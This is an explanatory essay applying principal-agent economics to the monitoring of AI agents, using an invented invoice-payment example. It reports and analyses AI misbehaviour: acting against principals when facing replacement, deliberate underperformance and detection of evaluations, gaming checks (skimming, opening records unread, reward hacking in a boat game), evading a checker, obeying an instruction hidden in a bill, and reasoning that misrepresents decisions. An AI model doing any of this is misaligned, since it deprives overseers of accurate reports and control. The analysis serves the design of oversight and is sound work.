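# Delegating tasks to AI agents that cannot be fully observed: when to monitor, when to monitor less, and what limits on loss to require

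## What it means to delegate a task to an AI agent

Delegating a task means having another party carry it out and leaving that party some discretion over the method. In economics, the principal delegates the task and bears the result, and the agent carries it out. The economist Stephen Ross wrote in 1973 that agency is one of the oldest and most common forms of social interaction. For example, an employee acts for an employer, a physician for a patient, and a manager for the shareholders.

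Firms now delegate to AI agents as well. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can plan a series of steps, use other software and complete a task with little human involvement. An agent might write a change to a company's software and submit it, or read a supplier's bill, match it to an order and release the payment. The principal sees only part of this work and cannot assume that the agent pursues exactly what the principal wants, so the principal has to decide how much to check and how much to risk.

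Delegating a task requires giving the agent some discretion. Using a calculator is not delegation, because the calculator makes no decisions. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the agency relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives it some authority to make decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds responsibility and accountability for the outcome, and allows either role to be filled by a human or an AI system. The principal may therefore be a program that splits up a large job and assigns the pieces to other agents.

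The law defines "agent" more narrowly than economics does. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that under American common law a computer program cannot be an agent, only an instrument of whoever uses it, though some legal scholars dispute this. In the economic sense, an agent needs only some discretion and a principal who bears the result.

### Hidden action and hidden information

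Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted the principal's difficulties into two types. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and the outcome depends partly on chance. If the outcome depended only on the agent's action, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. A patient cannot judge a physician's care this way, because some patients recover under careless doctors and some fail to recover under excellent ones. The resulting problem is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where having a fire policy can make a property owner less careful. An AI agent told to compare every bill with the delivery record might skip the comparison and still make mostly correct payments, because most bills are correct.

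Hidden information is a different problem, in which the agent has observed something the principal has not. The principal may therefore watch the action itself and still not know whether it was appropriate. Arrow's example is life insurance, where applicants know more than the insurer about their chance of dying young. If everyone pays the same premium, people at high risk buy more cover and people at low risk buy less, which insurers call adverse selection.

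With an AI agent, the hidden facts that matter most are about the agent itself: which aims its training has produced, what it can do, and what it has taken in from documents the principal never read. Arrow's human agents know such facts about themselves, while the principal does not. One remedy he describes is to offer people a menu of terms so that their choices reveal their type. This requires a party that knows its own type and cares about the price. But it may be that nobody, including the developer, knows how an AI agent will handle an unfamiliar kind of bill, in which case the agent has no private knowledge to reveal through its choice.

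In practice, the principal often cannot tell the two problems apart. A wrong payment looks the same whether the agent skipped a step it could have performed or was unable to perform it. Tomašev and colleagues write that when AI agents delegate to one another, the work is currently too opaque to distinguish incompetence from malice.

### Agency cost, and why monitoring is part of it

Jensen and Meckling wrote about managers who run companies with other people's money, but held that the same problem arises in every organisation and every cooperative effort. They measured it by agency cost, which is the sum of monitoring expenditure, bonding expenditure and residual loss. Monitoring expenditure is what the principal spends to control the agent's behaviour, as when a firm pays a clerk to compare some of the agent's payments with the purchase orders. Bonding expenditure is what the agent's side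 spends to assure the principal that the agent will not take certain harmful actions, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. For example, the vendor of a payment agent might buy insurance that refunds misdirected payments. Residual loss is the harm that remains after this spending, such as a duplicate bill that the agent pays and nobody notices.

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" broadly, to cover budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. For AI agents, it is more useful to define monitoring narrowly, as the principal's use of time, money or other resources to find out what the agent did or whether the result is right. A cap on the size of a payment limits the damage, but it isn't monitoring in this sense because the principal learns nothing from it about the payments below the cap.

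Because monitoring is one of the terms in the sum, minimizing residual loss does not necessarily minimize the total. More checking usually reduces losses, but past some point the extra checks cost more than the losses they prevent. A principal who checks every task by repeating it pays for the work twice. Often the principal could not repeat the task anyway, having hired the agent for a skill the principal lacks. Tomašev and colleagues note that for high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring may add enough overhead to make a human cheaper.

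### Trust and trustworthiness

If checking costs money, not checking saves money, and some philosophers and computer scientists define trust by that saving. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo writes in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, "Delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust". Her *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) begins with software agents that buy and sell among themselves. On her account, trust is a property of how a purchase proceeds rather than a second relation between buyer and seller. A buyer that trusts a seller skips the enquiries it would otherwise make about the seller. Trust is therefore specific to a task, and trusting an eBay seller to deal honestly gives no reason to trust the same person as a lawyer. The trusting party saves the effort of both performing the task and supervising it.

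She even proposes a scale. Let x be the level of resources, from 0 to 1, that the trusting party spends on the task and on supervision. The level of trust is then

y = (1 − 2x)³

which gives 1 (full trust) when the party spends nothing, 0 when x is one half, and −1 (full distrust) when x is 1. The cube is a stipulation. Taddeo includes it to allow for context and urgency and says that other odd powers would serve, so the exact values carry little weight. The direction is what counts, with more supervision meaning less trust.

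Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who also work on trust among software agents, treat trust as the trusting party's estimate of how able and willing the other is to do the task. In *Trust and Control* (2000), they call this trust in the agent itself strict trust and contrast it with monitoring, because to the extent that the principal controls the agent, it is not relying on the agent's own competence and goodwill. They also allow for a broader trust in the whole arrangement, which checks and guarantees can strengthen. A firm that inspects every payment may trust its payment process a good deal while hardly trusting its agent. Taddeo objects that accounts of trust as a belief leave out its effects on behaviour, but the two views agree on how trust relates to monitoring. Game theorists have since built models in which trusting a partner means checking it less often.

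Trust describes the principal's conduct or state of mind, while trustworthiness is a property of the agent that determines whether it deserves that trust. Taddeo measures a software agent's trustworthiness as the number of successful actions divided by the number of attempts at a similar goal. The trusting party compares that ratio with a threshold, which has a minimum because it makes no sense to rely on another agent when that brings more risk and no more benefit than doing the job oneself.

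People can trust something without good reason to think it trustworthy. Taddeo imagines two customers who let their banks pay their bills automatically. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen every past bill go through. The other picked a bank indiscriminately to avoid thinking about bills. Both trust their banks, because they delegate the task and don't supervise it, but only the first has grounds to. On a larger scale, Taddeo warns of a "trust and forget" dynamic, in which people stop noticing a technology until something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, software that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Taddeo does not conclude that people should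 supervise every run of such a system, because that would take so much time that using it would no longer be feasible.

A track record exists only if somebody has checked that the earlier tasks succeeded. Taddeo's software agents therefore deal with each other without trust at first. A principal who hopes to check less later must either check now or rely on other people's checks, as the users of a reputation site do. The record must also come from conditions that resemble the real work. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed.

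### How an AI agent differs from an employee

The classical theory assumes a human agent, and several of its remedies fit an AI agent badly. An AI agent isn't paid, so the principal can't offer it a bonus or withhold its salary. Fines have the same problem. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. A developer could program an agent to care about its own funds, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to resolve. Penalties can still reach the vendor, which does have money to lose. But they may not address the cause of the problem, because an AI agent often fails through incompetence, while the classic worry about a human agent is disloyalty. For example, a customer-service agent gains nothing by misstating company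 policy in an unfamiliar case.

However, the principal can run an AI agent through simulated tasks many times before giving it a real one, which few employees would tolerate.

AI agents also produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. Its human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting more code changes skip human review. The share of proposed changes that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

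The study found no sudden drop in quality. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the data come from one company, and two weeks is only long enough to reveal faults that appear quickly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a wider pattern of code volume growing faster than review capacity, which may lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes sharp disagreement over the remedy. The software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to agents, while other developers insist that a human must stay accountable at every step.

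Finally, a firm that needs more capacity can run more copies of the same AI agent, but the copies share its faults. Ten copies may all misread one supplier's layout on every bill until someone notices, whereas ten clerks would misread different invoices for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about whole economies of agents, where failures become correlated and can cascade if many principals delegate to too few distinct systems. Copying does help monitoring, though, since a fault found in one copy is probably present in all of them, and the firm can correct it everywhere at once.

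### An example: paying invoices

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month and is considering giving the work to an AI agent. The figures here are invented. The firm's staff cost $8 an invoice, including the cost of their errors. The agent costs $1 an invoice, not including the cost of its errors. A clerk can check one of the agent's invoices for $3, and checking catches 90% of errors. Each wrong payment that nobody catches costs the firm $400. An error that a check catches costs nothing beyond the check.

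Five symbols describe the firm's position.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate: the share of tasks the agent gets wrong, by mistake or by design | Unknown at the outset |
| a | Checking rate: the share of tasks the principal checks | The firm's choice |
| q | Catch rate: the probability that a check reveals an error that is there | 0.9 |
| c | Check cost: what one check costs | 3 dollars |
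| L | Loss: what one uncaught error costs | 400 dollars |

The error rate p counts every wrong payment, whatever the cause, so it includes errors from both hidden action and hidden information. The firm can estimate p but cannot observe it directly. The checking rate a and the catch rate q are easy to confuse. A firm that checks every invoice has a equal to 1, but it still misses one error in ten because q is 0.9. A wrong payment can get through because nobody checked the invoice or because someone checked it and missed the error.

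The example is simpler than a real accounts department. Every wrong payment loses the same amount, and no check flags a correct one. The catch rate stays at 90% no matter how many invoices the clerk has already seen that day, though reports of reviewer fatigue in software give some reason to doubt that it would. It would also fall if the agent's errors looked right on inspection. The error rate p is an average, so it can be the same whether the errors are scattered over hundreds of suppliers or come from a single fault that affects every bill from one supplier. A clerk who checks a handful of invoices at random could easily miss the single fault.

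## Describing how the agent's incentives depart from the principal's aim

The error rate p depends partly on how the agent reads each invoice, so a principal who cannot watch the agent read must consider what the agent gains by reading well. Economists study this problem with the hidden-action model, which *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) calls arguably the central model of contract theory.

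### The hidden-action model

In the setup described in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024), the principal first commits to a reward rule, which sets a payment for each possible outcome. The agent, knowing the rule, picks an action and bears its cost. The action and chance together determine the outcome, and the principal then makes the corresponding payment. Because the principal sees the outcome but never the action, the payment can depend only on the outcome.

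A workable rule must satisfy two constraints. Under the participation constraint, the agent's expected reward minus the cost of its action must be at least what it would get by turning the job down. Under the incentive constraint, the action the principal wants must leave the agent at least as well off as any other action. Many versions add limited liability, meaning the principal can withhold payment but cannot fine the agent. For each action, the principal finds the cheapest payments that would lead the agent to choose it, then adopts the rule that leaves the principal the most after payment.

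If the principal could see the action, the incentive constraint would no longer matter. The principal would pay the agent enough to cover the cost of the best action, but only if the agent took it. Economists call this result the first-best, and the principal usually cannot achieve it when the action is hidden.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the shortfall with a gold mine. A miner who works hard brings up $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 otherwise. If he shirks, the probabilities are reversed. Under a fixed wage the miner shirks, because working hard is a burden and does not raise his pay, and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433.

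Suppose hard work costs the miner about $33. Then $100 is the smallest bonus that will get him to work hard, because effort raises his chance of earning it by only a third. If the owner could watch him, the owner would pay $33 for the work and keep $1,467. Without watching, the owner pays $67 on average, and the miner keeps the extra $33 or so, which economists call an agency rent. Competition does not remove this rent. Another miner could offer to work for a $60 bonus, but the owner has no reason to accept because he would shirk at that price.

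The agent's rent would disappear if the agent could buy the project. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that a principal can reach the first-best outcome by selling the project to an agent who doesn't mind risk and has enough money. The agent pays a lump sum and keeps everything the project earns, so it has an incentive to choose the most productive action. Most agents lack the money or dislike the risk, so the principal has to trade the agent's productivity against its own share of the proceeds.

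### A worked case: reading carefully or skimming

Suppose the invoice agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong if it reads carefully and 3% wrong if it skims, and that skimming saves it effort worth k per invoice. These figures are invented, like the others in the example. With no checking, skimming costs the firm an extra $10 per invoice on average (2.5% of $400). The agent bears none of that loss, so it skims even if k is only a few cents.

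Now let the clerk check every invoice and catch 90% of the errors.

| | Careful reading | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance that the clerk finds an error | 0.45% | 2.7% |
| Effort saved per invoice | 0 | k |

Skimming raises the chance of a finding by 2.25 percentage points. If each finding costs the agent a penalty F, skimming costs it 0.0225F in expectation and saves it k. Careful reading therefore pays only if

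F ≥ k / (0.025 × 0.9) ≈ 44k.

The penalty has to be 44 times the effort saved, even though the clerk checks every invoice, because 97.3% of skimmed invoices still produce no finding. It would have to be larger if the clerk checked fewer.

A careful agent sometimes pays the penalty too. Its expected penalty is 0.45% of 44k, or 0.2k per invoice, so the firm must pay at least 1.2k per invoice to meet the participation constraint for careful reading (counting the effort of skimming as zero). Limited liability makes careful reading far more expensive, because a firm that can't impose a penalty would have to offer a bonus of 44k for every invoice that passes without a finding, in return for effort worth k.

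Employers can pay less by judging a longer record. Over a month of 10,000 invoices, the clerk would find about 45 errors by a careful agent and about 270 by a skimming one. The firm could tell the two apart almost with certainty, and a monthly bonus worth slightly more than the total effort saved by skimming would be enough to induce careful reading. But this assumes that the agent reads every invoice the same way. An agent that could vary its reading might skim until its errors approached the limit for earning the bonus.

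### What effort and reward mean for an AI agent

An AI agent doesn't get tired or draw a salary, so k and F must have other sources. The effort cost k stands for whatever has made the agent less likely to do the task the longer way. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the reward function deducts points for long outputs or heavy computation, training favours an agent that skips the delivery record when doing so rarely changes the result. The firm can also create an effort cost by capping the computation allowed for each invoice or by instructing the agent to clear the queue before noon.

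The penalty F also applies mainly during training. An error that the firm's clerk finds next March doesn't affect the agent's incentives unless somebody uses the finding to retrain it, or the agent already acts to avoid such findings. The inequality is therefore easiest to read as a condition on the developer. A developer who deducts one point for the extra reading must deduct at least 44 for each error found, assuming the grader also catches 90%. Deducting only ten points per error would tend to train the agent to skim. The firm that buys the agent usually doesn't know either deduction.

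Limited liability matters less in training, since a developer can subtract points as easily as add them. The participation constraint still applies in a different form, because an AI agent can often stop or pass the work to a person. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), an agent that terminates at some step counts as rejecting the contract for that step, and neither receives payment nor bears any cost. An invoice agent that loses 44 points for each error found and nothing for referring an invoice to a clerk may learn to refer every invoice. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward completed invoices as well.

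The same paper defines the incentive constraint using the agent's own model of how its actions lead to outcomes. If the firm checks everything but the agent acts as if nobody will look, no penalty, however large, affects how carefully it reads. The opposite mistake helps the firm, since an agent that expects constant checks may keep reading carefully after the checks become rare.

Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives, while AI developers try to program the right goals into the agent from the start. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, argue that the two approaches are equivalent at a deeper level, because a principal uses incentives when it has little power to change the agent's design. Parents and military leaders do change people's goals to some extent, and programmers often have to work around software they can't rewrite. A firm that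 licenses a payment agent can change its instructions but not its training, so its position is closer to an employer's than to a developer's.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

In the worked case, the firm knows exactly what it wants and only struggles to see whether the agent does it. Usually a firm also struggles to write down what it wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly, but economists and lawyers agree that people can rarely write one. The parties fail to foresee some circumstances, and others would take too much effort to think through. A court may not be able to verify what happened, and sometimes the parties deliberately leave a term open until they know more.

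Each of these reasons has a counterpart in reward design. A designer may overlook a side effect, decide that coding for a rare case isn't worth the work, or want something that no known training method can teach. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". An instruction to pay every invoice that matches a purchase order has the same kind of gap, because it makes no exception for an order that a manager cancelled by phone or a bill whose bank details changed the day before.

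A human clerk would probably stop at the changed bank details even without a rule about them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why using the example of a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract and because breaking the vase might cost her money, harm her reputation or trouble her conscience. A robot with the same written reward would knock the vase over. Language models have since learned much about such customs from text, and a current agent might well question the bank details. But an agent that knows a custom may still not follow it if its training rewarded something else.

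When a task has several parts, a strong reward for the part that can be measured draws effort away from the part that can't, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. In accounts work, the firm can count the invoices processed and the errors found, but it can't easily count the suspicious bills that a more alert agent would have queried. The 44k penalty could therefore backfire, because it applies only to errors that the clerk can recognise. The agent may become very good at avoiding those errors while neglecting others.

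As one remedy, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose an equivalent of selling the firm to the agent, in which the designer would reward the system for the wider results of its work as well as for the narrow task. They suggest that the designer of a social network's photo-tagging system might also reward it for the network's size or penalise it for bad publicity. For the invoice agent, this could mean a score based on the firm's total payment losses over a year. That score would include the bills the agent did not query, but it would arrive late and depend on much besides the agent, so it would provide little information about any single invoice for use in training.

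### Whose aim the agent serves

Korinek and Balwit describe three steps at which an objective can go wrong. The principal has to work out what it wants and convey this to the agent, and the agent has to turn it into the right actions. A firm might ask for prompt payment and realise later that it needed to conserve cash. It might write "pay on time" and find the agent paying every bill on the day it arrives. Or the agent might understand the rule but misread a due date. Checking works best on the misread date. It doesn't catch the firm's mistake about what it wanted, because whoever checks the payments uses the same mistaken rule.

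Korinek and Balwit also distinguish direct alignment, in which the system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. They imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system increases both user engagement and political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment. If he sees it and keeps running the system, it has failed at social alignment, because it does what its operator wants but harms other people.

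An invoice agent could fail in the second way by disputing correct bills from small suppliers, so that the suppliers wait longer for their money while the firm earns interest on it. If the firm approves, these disputes don't count as errors in p, and more monitoring will not reduce them. The remedy has to come from outside the firm, and Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and markets.

### How far the economic model carries over

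If AI agents raise the same problems as human ones, economists' experience with human agents might show how bad those problems can get. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Christiano had suggested that people might gradually lose control of society as AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure and some came to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson read this as a claim that agency rents and failures would grow until AI left people much worse off, and he found no support for it in a very large literature. He thought it more plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Economists have found many things that make agency problems worse, such as hidden actions and noisy outcomes, but greater intelligence in the agent is not among them. Most models assume a perfectly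 rational agent, and the rents in them are still modest.

Hanson also imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse on average with more capable advisers.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked several economists how well this evidence transfers to AI, and concluded that it offers little support either way. They also asked Christiano, who said that his scenario requires AI systems to extract only ordinary rents. In that scenario, the danger comes later, when the systems have used those rents to become rich and influential competitors. Agency models cover what an agent extracts while doing its task, but not what it does with the proceeds.

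The models also rarely describe the situation that worries people, in which the agent reasons better than the principal or can take actions she hasn't thought of. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and most models assume that she knows every action open to the agent. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told them that a principal who lacks this knowledge is easy to model. If she rewards lower carbon dioxide and hasn't thought of a chemical reaction that achieves this by killing everyone, she may end up rewarding the agent for causing that reaction. He suggested that economists neglect such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions, and warned against inferring that such cases can't happen.

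Hanson was unpersuaded, and replied in the discussion under the post that people complain about every area of theory that its models are limited and sensitive to their assumptions. He argued that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that if models that ignore this explained real cases badly, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. Another participant answered that some theories have earned more trust than others, since physicists can send a probe to a distant planet while practical results in economics are largely guesswork. Contract theorists share part of the worry. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe optimal contracts as potentially opaque and brittle, and turn to simpler ones that pay the agent a fixed share of the outcome.

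The other disputed assumption is that somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had objected that courts and police might be unable to restrain an advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson thought the assumption reasonable for AIs about as capable as people, and added that people would stop using AIs they couldn't hold to an agreement. A commenter doubted that people would stop, because they might accept small, regular losses in return for larger benefits and be unprepared for a rare disaster. Another commenter thought legal enforcement was irrelevant, arguing that people delegate to an AI by setting its motives, so the "contract" is the AI's motivational system and enforces itself. This seems right but incomplete, because the AI will act on whatever motives training actually produced, and the developer may not know what these are.

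A little direct evidence exists on how language models behave as agents. Replying to Hanson's post, S. Phelps described a 2023 experiment with R. Ranson in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more finely when the researchers changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. These models are old and the task was small, but the result is a reason to test whether an agent responds to incentives at all before relying on a penalty to control it.

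Much of this dispute matters little to a firm with an invoice agent, since both sides accept that an agent may gain something at the principal's expense when their interests differ and the principal observes it imperfectly. Garrett's point does matter to the firm, because a reward rule covers only the outcomes the firm has thought of, and modest rents in a model do not limit the loss from an action nobody foresaw.

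### An agent that errs and an agent that opposes the principal

The skimming agent makes wrong payments as a by-product of saving effort and gains nothing from the errors themselves. An agent that is bad at reading tables also makes wrong payments without aiming to, and both are erring agents. An opposed agent aims for something that the wrong payment itself brings about, such as money in a particular account, and may also try to hide the payment.

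Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a related distinction between weakly and strongly strategic systems. A weakly strategic system pursues its stated reward even when this leaves people worse off, which describes most systems with a misspecified objective. A strongly strategic system might manipulate people or resist changes to its reward. Strongly strategic systems were speculative when they wrote, but Rauba and colleagues now cite simulated tests from 2025 in which leading models acted against their principals when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The tests show that such behaviour is possible under pressure, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work like paying bills.

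In the invoice example, the firm's loss depends heavily on whether the agent is erring or opposed. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of 10,000 invoices wrong each month, which makes 50 wrong payments, and the clerk checks everything. If the agent is erring, the clerk catches about 45 of them and the firm loses $2,000. An opposed agent that can predict which errors the clerk will miss makes only those, so the catch rate falls from 0.9 to zero and the firm loses $20,000. An opposed agent might also wait for the largest invoice, which would raise the loss L above $400.

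The remedies also differ. Better training or clearer instructions may help an agent that lacks skill. A large enough penalty can deter an agent that skims, if the agent responds to penalties. For an opposed agent, the penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent hopes to gain, and the firm may be unable to estimate that. A good record is also weaker evidence about an opposed agent, because it may behave well only as long as it expects to be checked.

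Even an agent from a trustworthy vendor may err on most invoices and work against the firm on a few. If a supplier hides an instruction in the text of a bill and the agent obeys it, the agent is working for the supplier on that bill, though its other mistakes are still ordinary errors. The firm will underestimate its losses if it mistakes such opposition for error. If it assumes opposition where there is none, it will pay for checks and restrictions it doesn't need, which may use up the savings from delegating.

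## Choosing what to observe

Besides the payments, the firm can record which documents the invoice agent opened, how long it spent on each bill and what it wrote about its decision. Each record takes resources to collect and interpret, and some add nothing to what the firm already knows.

### Which signals are worth using

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, concluded that when a principal already pays by results, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In his version of the hidden-action model, the agent dislikes both risk and effort. Paying by results exposes the agent to bad luck, and the principal has to compensate it for that risk. Additional information helps the principal distinguish bad luck from low effort, so the principal can get the same effort while imposing less risk.

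Under the informativeness principle in economics, a signal is worth using if it carries information about the agent's action that the other signals don't. To test a new signal, the principal holds fixed everything it already observes and asks whether the signal would still be more likely under one action than another.

Suppose the firm already knows which invoices its clerk found errors on, and is considering two more records. The access log shows whether the agent opened the delivery record before paying. The ledger shows correction entries, which the accounts office posts for nine in ten of the errors the clerk finds. The figures are again invented.

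| Record | Careful reading | Skimming | Given what the clerk found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery record not opened | 1% of invoices | 80% of invoices | Still far more likely under skimming |
| Correction entry in the ledger | 0.41% of invoices | 2.43% of invoices | Equally likely under both |

Once the firm knows whether the clerk found an error, the correction entry adds no information about whether the agent skimmed. An entry is made only after a finding, and then with a 90% chance however the agent read the invoice. Entries are six times as common when the agent skims because findings are too. Penalising the agent for entries as well as findings would only make the size of the penalty more random.

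The access log, by contrast, reduces the penalty the firm needs from 44 times the effort saved, k, to about 1.3k. Skimming raises the chance of a finding by the clerk by only 2.25 percentage points, but it raises the chance of an unopened delivery record by 79 points, so a penalty of k / 0.79 is enough. A careful agent then loses about 0.013k per invoice in undeserved penalties instead of 0.2k.

Holmström also derived how much each result should change the agent's pay. For a principal who is indifferent to risk, his formula reduces to

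1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

Here s(x) is the payment for result x, U′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, and λ and μ are constants set by the participation and incentive constraints. The function f gives the probability of each result under action a, and fₐ is the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises. The ratio fₐ/f is positive when more effort makes a result more likely and negative when it makes the result less likely. Pay increases with this ratio, and a further signal is useful if it changes the ratio.

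One can read the ratio as a measure of how strongly a result suggests that the agent shirked. Holmström admitted that this reading is not quite accurate, because the principal in his model can work out what a rational agent will do. A firm that licenses an AI agent usually can't predict its behavior this way, so the firm does have to infer from the result whether the agent shirked.

The principle has limits. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports that economists regard it as perhaps the most robust result on moral hazard, but notes that Holmström's condition relies on a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in the agent's effort. An agent might prefer a large change, such as never opening the delivery record, and the paper supplies a condition that covers such cases. Limited liability is another difficulty, because a principal who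 is already paying nothing can't pay less when a new signal looks bad. A signal with some value may also cost more than it is worth. An access log costs very little per invoice, so its cost is easier to justify than that of a second clerk.

### Rewarding speed when correctness is harder to measure

If the firm starts to penalise unopened delivery records, the agent may learn to open them without reading them. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem, which also arises when teachers are paid by test scores. In their model, how hard the agent finds its work depends only on the total attention it gives to all its tasks, so giving more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others. They found that the incentive for any one activity should weaken as competing activities become harder to measure, and that a fixed wage can be best even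 when good measures of output exist and the agent responds strongly to pay.

The invoice agent has to divide its attention between speed and correctness. Suppose its developer awards s points for each invoice processed and deducts D points for each error that a grader finds. The grader checks everything and catches 90% of errors, and skimming lets the agent process two invoices in the time it needs to read one carefully. In that time, the agent expects to score

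- s − 0.0045D if it reads carefully, and
- 2s − 0.054D if it skims.

Careful reading scores higher only if D is at least about 20s. If the grader caught half as many errors, D would have to be about 40s. If it caught none, no deduction would work, and any reward for speed would train the agent to skim. The developer would then do better to give a fixed credit for clearing the queue by the deadline and nothing extra for finishing early, which resembles a fixed wage.

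The firm probably shouldn't want the extra speed anyway. Even if skimming halved the agent's cost of $1 an invoice, the firm would save 50 cents and lose an average of $10 more to errors on each unchecked invoice.

Holmström and Milgrom note that a principal can also encourage a task by restricting whatever competes with it. The payment system could hold the money until the agent enters the delivered quantity, which is harder to fake than opening a file. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The firm might have one agent copy amounts and dates from bills, with a strong reward for speed and accuracy, and another agent or a clerk judge whether a bill looks suspicious, with no reward for speed.

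### Outcome checks, action logs and written reasoning

The firm can observe the result, the agent's actions, or the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. These signals differ in cost and delay, and each can leave out something that another would show.

| Signal | Cost | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | $3 an invoice in the example | At best when the work is finished, sometimes months later | Errors that look right, and careless work that happened to succeed |
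| Action log | Little to record, more to interpret | Almost none | Whether the agent used what it opened, and anything it did outside the logged systems |
| Written reasoning | Little to store, but slow for a person to read | Almost none | Influences on the decision that the agent didn't write down |

An outcome check comes closest to measuring what the firm cares about, whether the payment was right. But it is weak evidence of how the agent worked, since an agent that skims still gets 97% of invoices right. An action log can expose skimming sooner, and software can read it before the money leaves the account. Tomašev and colleagues consider such process monitoring essential for long or critical tasks, although it takes more resources than checking outcomes.

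Many language models write out intermediate steps before they act. These steps can show an intention that a log can't, such as a plan to skip a comparison. But what a model writes doesn't always match what produced its decision. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned of this in 2026, though they also wrote that safety may require inspecting legible reasoning steps. They didn't say how often the mismatch occurs, so a firm can't assign a catch rate to reading an agent's reasoning as it can to a clerk's check.

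Another problem, Rauba and colleagues observe, is that a supervisor usually sees an explanation written after the decision rather than the reasoning that preceded it. They expect inspection to become harder if advanced models reason in internal numerical states instead of words.

Written reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the agent writes that it will skip the delivery record, the firm has good evidence of skimming. The firm learns little from a statement that the quantities match, because a skimming agent could write the same thing. It learns more by comparing that statement with the access log, which may show that the agent never opened the record. Training could also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence, because a developer who rewards careful-looking reasoning may get it from an agent that skims.

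Sometimes an outside agent's owner refuses to reveal its data or methods. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party prove it ran a specified computation correctly without disclosing the data. Such a proof could establish that the agent applied the firm's matching rule to every bill, but not that the rule was a good one.

They also propose choosing tasks to suit the available checks. Before delegating a job, a principal would keep splitting it until it could verify the output of each piece. This works well for tasks with a right answer, such as copying a total from a bill. Deciding whether a supplier is behaving oddly is harder to split, so the firm may have to leave that decision to a person or accept a weak check.

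### When the agent delegates to another agent

The invoice agent may pass work on, for example by sending scanned bills to a second agent that specialises in reading them. The firm can then observe even less. It has no contract with the second agent and may not know that it exists, since the first agent's vendor may prefer not to name its suppliers. Rauba and colleagues list what even a supervising agent can't see of the agents below it, including what they have read and the internal parameters that shape their behaviour, and the firm is one step further from the second agent than the invoice agent is.

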